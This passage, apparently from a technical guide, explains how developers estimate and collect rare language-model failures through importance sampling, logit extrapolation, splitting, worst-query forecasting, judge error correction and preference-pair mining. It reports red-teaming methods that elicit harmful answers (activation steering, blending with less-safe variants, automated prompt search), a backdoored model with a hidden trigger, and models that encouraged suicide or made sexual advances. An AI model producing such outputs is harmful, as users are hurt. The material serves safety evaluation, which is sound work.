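The expected number of failures is $Np$, and the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures turn up, regardless of the number of rollouts. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That takes 100 million rollouts at a failure rate of one in a million, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that it takes 100 billion at one in a billion.

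A test without any failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ rollouts are all clean is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$, which drops below 5% once $np$ exceeds 3. A developer who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$.

If none of 10,000 test rollouts fail, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, that allows for as many as 300,000 failures a day, though the result is also consistent with 1,000 or zero. Seeing one failure would not help much either. The estimated rate would be 100 in a million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 560 in a million. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, the developer needs about three million rollouts without a failure.

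Measuring the rate also requires judging every rollout. If an automated judge wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms in three million rollouts. At a true failure rate of one in a million, those rollouts will contain about three real failures. A person can check the roughly 300 flagged answers, but nobody will read the other three million for failures the judge missed.

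Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used plain sampling on a large scale to measure how much a short test misses. They gave five open, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak (a trick to get around safety training). They first generated one answer per request with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request, and an automated judge scored them all.

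| Model | Harmful answer under greedy decoding | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request even affected which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. These requests openly ask for something harmful, so the rates are probably much higher than for harmless requests, such as asking for a pancake recipe. Even so, the experiment took more than three million rollouts per model and could barely detect a rate of one in 10,000 on any single request.

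### Importance sampling

Importance sampling saves rollouts by drawing them from a model that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. It works as follows:

1. Build a proposal model, a variant of the policy that shows the harmful behavior much more often.
2. Sample $N$ outputs from the proposal model and have the judge mark each as a failure, $h(y)=1$, or not, $h(y)=0$.
3. For each failure, compute the importance weight, which is the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the proposal model. Both probabilities come from multiplying token probabilities, so this step needs no further sampling.
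4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by $N$.

If $\pi$ is the policy and $q$ the proposal model, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim q(\cdot\mid x)$$

On average, this estimate equals the true rate. The proposal model generates a failure $y$ with probability $q(y\mid x)$, and the estimate weights it by $\pi(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$. When we take the average, $q$ cancels and leaves the sum of $\pi(y\mid x)$ over all failures, which is $p$. This holds as long as the proposal model gives some probability to every failure that the policy can produce.

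The pancake insult has a rate of one in a million. If a proposal model insults the user half the time, and makes every insult more likely by the same factor, each insult has a weight of 0.000002. In 1,000 rollouts, about 500 are insults, and their weights add up to 0.001. Dividing by the number of rollouts gives an estimate of one in a million, with a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need a billion rollouts to be as accurate.

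An ideal proposal model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the policy does. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single rollout would give $p$ exactly. Building such a model would require already knowing $p$, so in practice developers look for a model close to it.

Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by shifting the policy's internal activations toward harmful answers. They kept the proposal close to the policy in two ways. They mixed the two models' next-token probabilities, which limits how large a weight can become at any one token. They also let the proposal generate only the first part of an answer and had the original policy finish it, so the later tokens didn't affect the weight. They chose the strength of each adjustment using a tenth of the requests, then applied a single setting to all of them.

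The results generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain rollouts but took 10 to 20 times fewer rollouts. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts on two of the models, and it helped more where these were rarer. The reduction in rollouts may be larger for very rare failures, but this experiment can't confirm that, because 10,000 plain rollouts are too few to check an estimate far below one in 10,000. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's failure rate at 5 in a trillion, and the plain rollouts could not reveal even a thousandfold error in that estimate.

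### Failures that the proposal model misses

The pancake calculation assumed that the proposal model raises the probability of all insults equally. Suppose instead that the policy insults the user's cooking in one of every two million rollouts, and the user's kitchen equally often. The proposal model produces cooking insults in half of its rollouts but kitchen insults in only one of every 100,000. A cooking insult then has a weight of 0.000001, and a kitchen insult 0.05.

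In 99 out of 100 runs of 1,000 rollouts, no kitchen insult appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In most of the remaining runs, one appears, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. The estimates still average to the true rate over many runs, but a developer normally does only one. That run will probably contain around 500 failures with identical weights, so its estimate will look reliable.

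Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts that explain this. If $r$ is the proposal model's own failure rate, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term is large when the proposal model rarely fails. The second term depends on the chi-square divergence $\chi^2$, which measures how far the mix of failures under the proposal model differs from the mix under the policy. In the example, $r$ is a half, so the first term is 1, but the second is about 25,000. With 1,000 rollouts, the relative error is about 500%, compared with 3% from the first term alone.

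The usual diagnostics measure how much the importance weights vary within the sample, so they can't show that important failures are missing from it. A developer could build two proposal models in different ways and see whether their estimates agree, or test the method on prompts where failures are common enough to measure by plain sampling. Neither check is conclusive. For example, both proposal models can miss the same failures.

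Long outputs make the failure rate harder to estimate because the importance weight is a product of the two models' probability ratios at every token. If the models' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

### Training a proposal model for one-in-a-billion events

A proposal model like the one Angell and colleagues built requires examples of the bad behavior, and tuning it requires some actual failures. For very rare events, a developer may have neither. Yang and colleagues propose Iterative Unalignment, which instead trains a copy of the policy on a signal that rises as the failure gets closer, even if no failure has happened yet. For an agent that might delete important data, this signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. A penalty for moving away from the original policy keeps the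 copy from settling on one easy way to fail, and the training process strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

The main test event was the appearance of a chosen token in a short text. This event is rather artificial, but its true probability can be calculated. At every step the model gives the probability of the chosen token, so each rollout contributes information even when the token never appears. This produced reliable reference values for events as rare as one in a billion.

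In tests on GPT-2 Small with 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 rollouts to estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Training the proposal model takes far more computation than the 1,100 rollouts, but even with training included, plain sampling used more than 800 times as much computation.

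The gains were much smaller for events that involved several tokens. The best saving was 35-fold when three words had to appear in a given order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the more common of these events, the method used more compute than plain sampling because of the training. The single-token tests also had an ideal training signal, the probability of the token. Harmful behaviors seldom have such a signal, and the experiments didn't include any realistic ones. The 800-fold figure is therefore best read as evidence that one-in-a-billion estimates are possible.

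### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach is to measure the failure rate where it is high and extrapolate. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe variant of itself. At each token they take a weighted average of the two models' logits, with a weight of $\alpha$ on the original:

$$z_\alpha=\alpha\,z_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{less safe}}$$

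As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, harmful answers become rarer. Empirically, once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line. Logit Path Extrapolation therefore measures the rate at several values of $\alpha$ where failures are still easy to observe, fits a line to the logarithms of those rates, and extends it to $\alpha=1$. For example, if the rate is 10% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1% at $\alpha=0.6$, the estimated rate at $\alpha=1$ is one in a million.

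Extrapolation magnifies small errors. With 100 rollouts at each point, a true rate of 1% will quite often produce two failures instead of one. If the line were fitted through only two points, that extra failure could raise the final estimate from one in a million to about 3 in 100,000. The real method uses more points, which reduces the problem, but unlike importance sampling, it isn't guaranteed to be right on average. The straight line is also only an observed pattern, and it might bend in the range nobody can measure.

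Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests led to at least one harmful answer in 100,000 rollouts and some did not. The method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling to distinguish the two groups equally well. This figure applies to ranking requests by risk, and the gain in the accuracy of the estimated rates could be larger or smaller. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe variant as the proposal model, without the adjustments Angell and colleagues made to bring theirs closer to the policy.

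The method's main advantage is that it needs only a pass or fail result at the end of each run. A developer could therefore run the blended model through a long conversation or a complete automated attack, record how often something goes wrong, and extrapolate in the same way. The published experiment covers only single answers.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

If a failure can be more or less severe, a developer can approach it in stages. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the formula behind this idea. For a score $s$ and rising levels $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K$, where everything exceeds $L_0$ and only failures reach $L_K$,

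$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

The developer can split a failure rate of one in a million into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The developer samples 1,000 rollouts, keeps the rudest 100, generates 1,000 new ones at least as rude as the least rude of those 100, and repeats. If the samples at every level were independent, 6,000 rollouts would give a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need over 18 million rollouts to match that. Real samples are less independent because each new batch is generated from the few rollouts kept from the last one.

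The film anecdote from the first section splits even more simply. The developer can calculate the probability that a reply opens with "I saw it last night" by multiplying token probabilities, without sampling anything, and gets 1 in 800,000. The developer then uses those words as a prefill and samples 100 continuations, of which about 80 contain an invented trip to the cinema. Multiplying the two rates gives a good estimate, about one in a million, from only 100 rollouts. This estimate covers only that one opening, so the total rate of invented cinema trips could be higher.

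When the developer doesn't know the opening, the splitting can happen during generation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) describes a method that generates many answers side by side and pauses at regular intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups, copy answers in the small groups, and discard some in the large ones. If 10 out of 1,000 unfinished answers sound irritated, the method might continue 500 irritated answers and 500 calm ones, but weight the irritated ones so that together they still count for 1% of the total. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that failed.

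Every token comes from the original policy, so there is no proposal model that could miss a kind of failure. The estimate is right on average however the developer forms the groups, but bad groups make it very noisy. On a task with toxic children's stories and a failure rate of 1.2 in 100,000, sorting by the toxicity score alone was worse than plain sampling, because the score carries little information about a story that has barely begun. Sorting by the model's internal activations first and the score later was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and the typical error of a single run was still larger than the failure rate.

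The method compared more favorably with importance sampling than with plain sampling. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with three kinds of harmful request and failure rates between 0.25% and 4%, its average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. These failures are not very rare, and the averages come from only five runs.

Splitting has a more lasting advantage over importance sampling when the developer later changes what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that milder stories also counted, and estimated the new rate from the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because its proposal model targeted the original, more toxic stories. The splitting estimates that used internal activations were within about 2%.

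### Rates over prompts

Nearly everything so far concerns the failure rate on one fixed prompt, where the randomness comes from the model's choice of words. It is little help in measuring failures like the wrong oven temperature, which are rare only because the prompts that trigger them are rare.

Even small changes to a prompt's wording can change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested, and estimated the failure rate for every version. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. In 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings.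 These are the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording changes the rate less, and a few rewordings softened the request. But a developer who measures the failure rate precisely for one wording may still learn little about what users will encounter.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) were the first to study failures that occur on rare prompts as a separate problem for language models, which they named low probability estimation. They estimated how often a random input would make a model produce a particular token when the model always output its most probable token. The models were tiny, with one to four layers, and the inputs were strings such as random Python code or Spanish words. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model to get reference values. The methods they tested could use only 65,536 inputs to estimate probabilities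 between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

One group of methods, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that trigger the token and reweights them. The other, activation extrapolation, works without searching for such inputs. Its best version splits each of the model's final activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may lead to the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat plain sampling.

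Wu and Hilton still see promise in the second approach, because searching for a trigger is sometimes hopeless. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating that hash's probability is easy because hashes behave like random numbers. The same might be true of a harmful behavior with a well-hidden trigger. So far, the evidence is limited to single tokens and very small models.

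Parulekar and Liu later applied splitting to the same problem and found that the ranking of methods depends on which errors matter more. Their method did better in most cases when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Giving underestimates much more weight seems more appropriate for a decision about releasing a model, since underestimating the failure rate gets people hurt, while overestimating it mostly creates extra work.

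### Forecasting the worst query

A developer may also want to know how likely the worst prompt is to elicit the harmful behavior once millions of people use the model. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a small test. They measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, take the ten highest, and convert each to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should follow a straight line for the highest scores. They fit that line and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

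Every tenfold increase in queries therefore divides the exponent of the highest failure rate by a constant factor. If the top 1% of queries have a failure rate of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$, each tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a failure rate of around $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 around 1.7%. Developers could thus use a test with 1,000 queries to predict a serious problem before observing it.

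Jones and colleagues mainly tested their forecasts on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence to save computation, but this poorly approximates the probability of giving the same instructions in any wording. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real answers and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts remained accurate. Importance sampling could reduce the computation needed for such measurements.

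The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries. This assumption fails if users adapt their questions to get around refusals, or if a new product attracts different users. The forecasts have also been tested over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion spans six.

### Choosing a method

If the developer can run enough rollouts to see a few dozen failures, plain sampling is the best choice because it has few ways to go wrong. For rarer failures, the choice depends mostly on the developer's access to the model and the kind of judge used.

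| Access and judge | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, pass/fail judge | Importance sampling | The proposal model misses a kind of failure |
| Model weights, a less safe variant, long pass/fail evaluation | Logit Path Extrapolation | The trend bends before it reaches the real model |
| Model weights, graded score | Splitting during generation | The score says little about unfinished answers |
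| Interface only, graded score | Splitting over prompts | The prompts are unlike those of real users |
| Interface only, pass/fail judge | Plain sampling with the $3/n$ limit, plus a forecast of the worst query | Very rare failures stay invisible |

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) provide a method for the fourth row that needs only the model's answers. It uses a separate open model to turn random numbers into prompts, scores each answer, and moves step by step toward prompts whose answers score worse. They estimated the probability of excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They warn that these probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts, so a developer can use them to compare models but not to predict how often users will see the problem.

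Importance sampling also produces many failures, which can serve as training examples if they resemble the policy's own. A developer who trains on them should build a new proposal model from the retrained policy before measuring the failure rate again. Training will probably remove the failures that the old proposal model produces most readily, and the ones that remain may be those it hardly ever generates. Reusing the old model could therefore give an estimate that is far too low.

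## Collecting examples of the failure

Proposal models produce many failures, but these may not resemble the policy's own. Sampling from the policy itself avoids this problem but takes much more compute.

### Keeping the worst of n

Best-of-n failure mining has four steps:

1. Sample $n$ rollouts for each prompt.
2. Score them with a reward model or an automated judge.
3. Keep the worst rollout for each prompt, provided that it really is a failure.
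4. Pair it with a good answer to the same prompt, usually the best-scored rollout, or use it alone as a negative example. A later section covers the losses for both cases.

Mining doesn't make failures more common, so finding each one still takes $1/p$ rollouts on average. With $n$ rollouts per prompt, the chance that a prompt yields at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$. For 64 rollouts and a failure rate of one in a thousand, that is about 6%, so a run over 1,000 prompts takes 64,000 rollouts and finds failures on roughly 62 of the prompts. To collect 1,000 pancake insults at one in a million, a developer would have to sample about a billion recipes. Mining still improves on ordinary on-policy training because the developer can generate rollouts without training on all of them and can reuse each failure in many updates.

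For the other 938 prompts, the worst rollout is just the weakest acceptable answer. Published recipes often keep it anyway. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. For safety prompts, a judge model scores each response from 1 to 5, and a pair qualifies if the better response scores above 3 and leads by at least one point. This rule doesn't require the worse response to be unsafe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a filter for the opposite problem, which discards any prompt for which no sampled answer is safe. When failures are rare, there will nearly always be a safe answer, and the prompts that need to be discarded are those that produced no failure.

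Sampling settings can also hide failures. The LLM-jp-4 recipe uses top-p sampling at 0.95, which restricts each token to the most probable candidates that together hold 95% of the probability. If an insult has to begin with a very improbable word, it will never appear under this setting, however many rollouts are sampled. Mining should use the deployed model's settings or no such restriction.

In public datasets, the answer labeled worse is not necessarily harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an automated judge's safety ratings of 92,840 answer pairs from two widely used safety datasets. In one dataset, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, and in the other, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe. Only 11.8% of all pairs contrasted a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one.

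### What mined pairs achieve

The best evidence for mining comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts and varied only the source of the pairs. Then they gave each model harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4o rated as maximally harmful. These are the results for four of the models:

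| Model | Best and worst of its own answers | Human-labeled pairs | GPT-4o's answer against its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 25% | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 41% | 66% |

For all six models, the model's own answers gave the lowest failure rate. But on a cruder keyword measure, pairs chosen from a pool of 11 models did as well or better every time. The failures were also common, so the experiment gives little evidence about rates of one in a million.

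The poor results with GPT-4o matter for choosing the good answer in a pair. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize superficial features instead of safety. They couldn't identify those features, because matching the pairs for length, formatting or relevance didn't help. This problem is easy to avoid with rare failures, because nearly all the other rollouts for the same prompt are good answers in the model's own style.

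More samples do not always give better preference pairs. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of rollouts per prompt from 5 to 200 and measured helpfulness. As the number grew, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one stopped improving the models and began to make some of them worse. Using an answer about two standard deviations below the mean score as the rejected one worked better, by about three percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The worst of five random samples was a practical substitute for that answer.

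That advice suits general helpfulness, but it would defeat the purpose here, because a one-in-a-million answer would lie almost five standard deviations below the mean if scores followed a normal distribution. A developer should therefore add mined failures to the ordinary pairs rather than replace those pairs. The same caution applies to *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which favors "hard" negatives whose scores are close to that of the preferred answer. It weights each rejected answer by the exponential of its reward, so an insult that scores 10 points below a dull recipe gets about 22,000 times less weight. This method is more useful for failures that the reward model penalizes only slightly.

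Good training curves don't guarantee a change in behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to make a small Portuguese-language model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one attempt, the pairs came from the model itself, and training reached almost perfect accuracy at preferring the right answer, but the text the model generated did not change, even on its training prompts. A model can widen the gap between the two answers in a pair while other harmful answers stay as likely as before. The test used only a handful of prompts, but the result is a good reason to sample the model again after training.

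In principle, a developer can repeat the cycle, collecting new failures from each retrained policy. Xiao and colleagues describe iterative generation and retraining as common practice, but Wang and colleagues ran only one round, and there is little evidence about how far repetition lowers the rate of rare harm. Each successful round also makes failures rarer, so the next round needs more samples to find them.

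### When most of the flags are wrong

Now suppose the judge makes mistakes, catching 90% of failures and wrongly flagging 0.1% of good answers. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a million rollouts contain 100 failures. The judge flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 good answers, so only about 8% of the flagged answers are failures.

| Failure rate | Failures flagged per million rollouts | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
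|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

The same judge looks excellent in a test where one answer in a hundred is bad. With a worse judge, most flagged answers are fine even when bad answers are much less rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect faulty citations, reports that if 2% of citations are faulty, 24 out of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are fine.

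Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, met this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts. They tune its instructions mainly to reduce false positives, because for rare violations these distort the measured rate far more than missed cases do. They also use a standard correction. If $r$ is the share of failures that the judge catches, $f$ its false-positive rate and $m$ the share of answers it flags, then

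$$p=\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

In the example above, $m$ is 0.00109, and the formula returns the true rate of one in 10,000. But if the developer had estimated $f$ as 0.0011 instead of 0.001, the corrected rate would be negative. The correction needs a very precise estimate of $f$, and it can't identify which flags are wrong.

The developer can filter out false alarms by passing only the 1,090 flagged answers to a slower and better judge, or to people. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 81 real failures and one good answer remain, and 99% of the remaining flags are correct. Real judges tend to make mistakes on the same answers, though. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 good answers remain, and only 14% of the remaining flags are correct. It therefore helps to give the second judge a different underlying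 model and different instructions. Both judges may also miss the same kind of failure, such as sarcasm, which would leave the training set with no examples of it.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that noise in the reward mainly slows learning as long as the reward stays informative. The same holds for mislabeled negatives in mining if the judge's mistakes are random. A good recipe is then the rejected answer about as often as the preferred one, so the effects roughly cancel. Only one pair in twelve would teach the model anything about insults, but the rest would do little damage.

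Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. A judge that flags "beat the eggs without mercy" as abusive will flag it every time, and the policy will learn to avoid harmless phrases. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) found that their first judge for self-harm counted applying ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. Their automated search for failures exploited such errors. They fixed the judge's instructions over several rounds, in which people labeled the answers the search had found and a language model revised the instructions to match the labels.

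### Making failures more common

Because plain mining takes so much compute, developers often collect failures in other ways. The simplest is to add a system prompt such as "insult the user at the end", sample answers and then remove the instruction, leaving an ordinary request paired with a bad answer. Activation steering, which Angell and colleagues used for their proposal models, produces bad answers without an instruction. The developer subtracts the model's average activations on harmless answers from those on bad answers, then adds the difference to the model's activations as it generates.

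Examples of the failure can also come from a less safe version of the same model. To build a baseline, *QA-LIGN* (2025) describes pairing answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with those from an uncensored variant and treating every uncensored answer as the bad one. This method needs no judge, but some uncensored answers will be harmless, and the pairs may differ in style as well as safety.

Sometimes a developer doesn't know what failure to ask for. *Model-difference amplification* looks for whatever a round of training changed and exaggerates it. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath compute the next-token logits of the model before and after training, and sample from

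$$z_{\text{amplified}}=z_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})$$

with $\alpha$ above zero. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's probability after training by $(\pi_{\text{after}}/\pi_{\text{before}})^{\alpha}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose training raised the probability of a hostile first word from one in a million to one in 10,000. With $\alpha=1$, the amplified model uses that word about once in a hundred answers, and the effect builds up over the following words.

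They tried it on three cases:

- They fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. It then gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage in about one of 10,000 rollouts. Amplification raised that to one in 30.
- A model in the middle of reinforcement learning refused a request to say something hurtful in all of 50,000 rollouts. The amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied once in 100, so amplification had given an early warning.
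- A third model had a hidden trigger that made it repeat a hateful phrase. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one of 5,000 rollouts, and in one of 50 with amplification.

A larger $\alpha$ makes the text less coherent, and the right value varied from 0.3 to 20 between cases. As Goodfire acknowledges, the method can reveal a behavior but can't measure how often it occurs. It also finds only behaviors that the latest training made more likely. If both versions of the model insult cooks equally often, their logits don't differ in a way that amplification could use to reveal the insults. If safety training made insults rarer, amplification will make them rarer still, and the developer should move toward the older model instead, as Pernice and Aranguri do when they blend in a less safe variant.

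### Searching prompts and user conversations

None of this helps with the wrong oven temperature, which the model readily gives when someone asks for the temperature in Roman numerals. To find such failures, the developer needs to search for prompts that trigger them. An *investigator agent* is a language model trained to write prompts that elicit a described behavior from another model. It proposes a prompt, a judge scores the reply, and reinforcement learning uses that score as the reward. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses such searches to set a lower bound on how often a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language, according to its profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. It is only a lower bound because a search can miss prompts that elicit the behavior.

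Chowdhury and colleagues, most of them at Transluce, used automated search to build WeirdChat, a public catalog of over 1,300 behavior patterns and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models. One search method evolves prompts using access to the model's internals, and the other generates and tests prompts in bulk. The researchers searched only for behavior that a single user message can trigger. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian, and a model called Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who had asked about cleaning grout. Other models encouraged suicide. Given the right prompt, the behavior was often not rare, appearing in anywhere from about 1% of responses to nearly all of them. The catalog therefore consists mostly of failures that, like the oven temperature, occur often on particular prompts. A developer with a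 different model would need to test whether the prompts work on it.

Conversations with real users contain the failures that matter most, including many that nobody thought to search for. But if a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and fails once per million, the judge from the earlier example would raise about 900 correct flags a day and a million false ones. A first filter that takes little compute is essential. For users whose settings allow it, OpenAI uses AI judges to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged, then has the judges consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong. This method would probably catch the pancake insult but not the oven temperature, because a cook who trusts the wrong number has no reason to be upset until the cake burns.

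Logs record the failures of the model already deployed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI, describes a way to use them to test its successor. The developer removes identifying details from logged conversations, keeps the beginning of each and has the new model continue it. This gives realistic prompts, but it doesn't make an insult like the pancake one any easier to sample. Privacy also limits who can use this method, and OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally have no access to such data.

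### How closely cheap failures match real ones

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested whether cheap methods produce the same failures as the policy itself. If $S$ is the set of all failures and $p(S)$ the failure rate, the distribution they want to sample from is

$$p_S(y)=\frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y\in S]}{p(S)}$$

The numerator is the policy's probability for $y$ if $y$ is a failure, and zero otherwise. Dividing by $p(S)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The result is the policy's distribution over failures, or *posterior*, and plain mining samples from it exactly.

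To learn what the true failures look like, they sampled one billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, with 50 million responses of at most 50 tokens for each of 20 real user prompts. They used simple text rules to label seven behaviors, including swearing, slipping into Chinese, mentioning goblins and repeating a word three times in a row. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior as tasks, with failure rates between about one in 100,000 and one in ten.

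A method receives the model and the labeling rule and has to build a sampler that shows the behavior in at least 10% of its responses. The benchmark then compares its failures, with distribution $q_S$, to the real ones using two KL divergences:

$$D_1=\sum_{y\in S}p_S(y)\,\big(\log p_S(y)-\log q_S(y)\big),\qquad D_2=\sum_{y\in S}q_S(y)\,\big(\log q_S(y)-\log p_S(y)\big)$$

The first measures *coverage* and is large if the policy produces failures that the sampler seldom produces. The second measures *realism* and is large if the sampler produces failures that the policy almost never produces. Both are zero for a perfect sampler. Each response contributes at most 50 to the first, because a single policy failure that the sampler never produces could otherwise make it infinite.

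Suppose almost all of the policy's insults are split evenly between the user's cooking and the user's kitchen, and one in a million is about the user's mother. A sampler that produces only the cooking insults, in the same proportions as the policy, gets a good realism score of 0.7 but a very poor coverage score of about 25. A sampler that divides its insults equally among all three subjects gets a good coverage score of 0.4 but a poor realism score of 4.

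Xun and colleagues measured compute in inferences, counting one for each response that a method generates, scores or trains on. Methods without training, such as prompting and steering, needed few inferences but hardly improved beyond about 100,000, and the failures they produced remained far from the real ones. The simplest training method, supervised fine-tuning on true failures from the policy, matched them only after about a million inferences and then kept improving. None of the five more sophisticated training methods from earlier research clearly outperformed it. Most of them learn from failures that they find during training, and on the rarest tasks they found too few to begin learning.

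Fine-tuning has the same difficulty in a milder form. At one failure per 100,000 responses, a budget of a million inferences, with a quarter reserved for training, yields about seven or eight true failures. Whether building a sampler is worthwhile depends on how many examples the developer needs. Collecting 1,000 failures by plain mining takes a million rollouts at a rate of one in 1,000, so a sampler would save nothing. At one in 100,000, plain mining takes 100 million rollouts, and a sampler that needs a few million inferences uses much less compute, if imperfect failures are good enough.

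When a user asked what "get sandbagged" means, the real failures were fairly normal explanations that contained a swear word. A fine-tuned sampler that used 3.7 million inferences produced similar explanations, with a realism score of 4.3. The best automatically chosen system prompt produced a hostile rant and scored 25, meaning its failures were typically tens of billions of times more likely with that prompt than among the policy's real failures. Steering produced gibberish with a swear word and scored 47.

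The benchmark uses a tiny model and simple behaviors. The methods that involve no training were also tested on two models with around 30 billion parameters, and there too they produced failures that were far from the real ones. Every method did worse than on the main tasks when tested on two behaviors from WeirdChat that are more serious, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a physical body. Even an explicit instruction to encourage suicide failed to reach the 10% threshold.

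### Why realism matters

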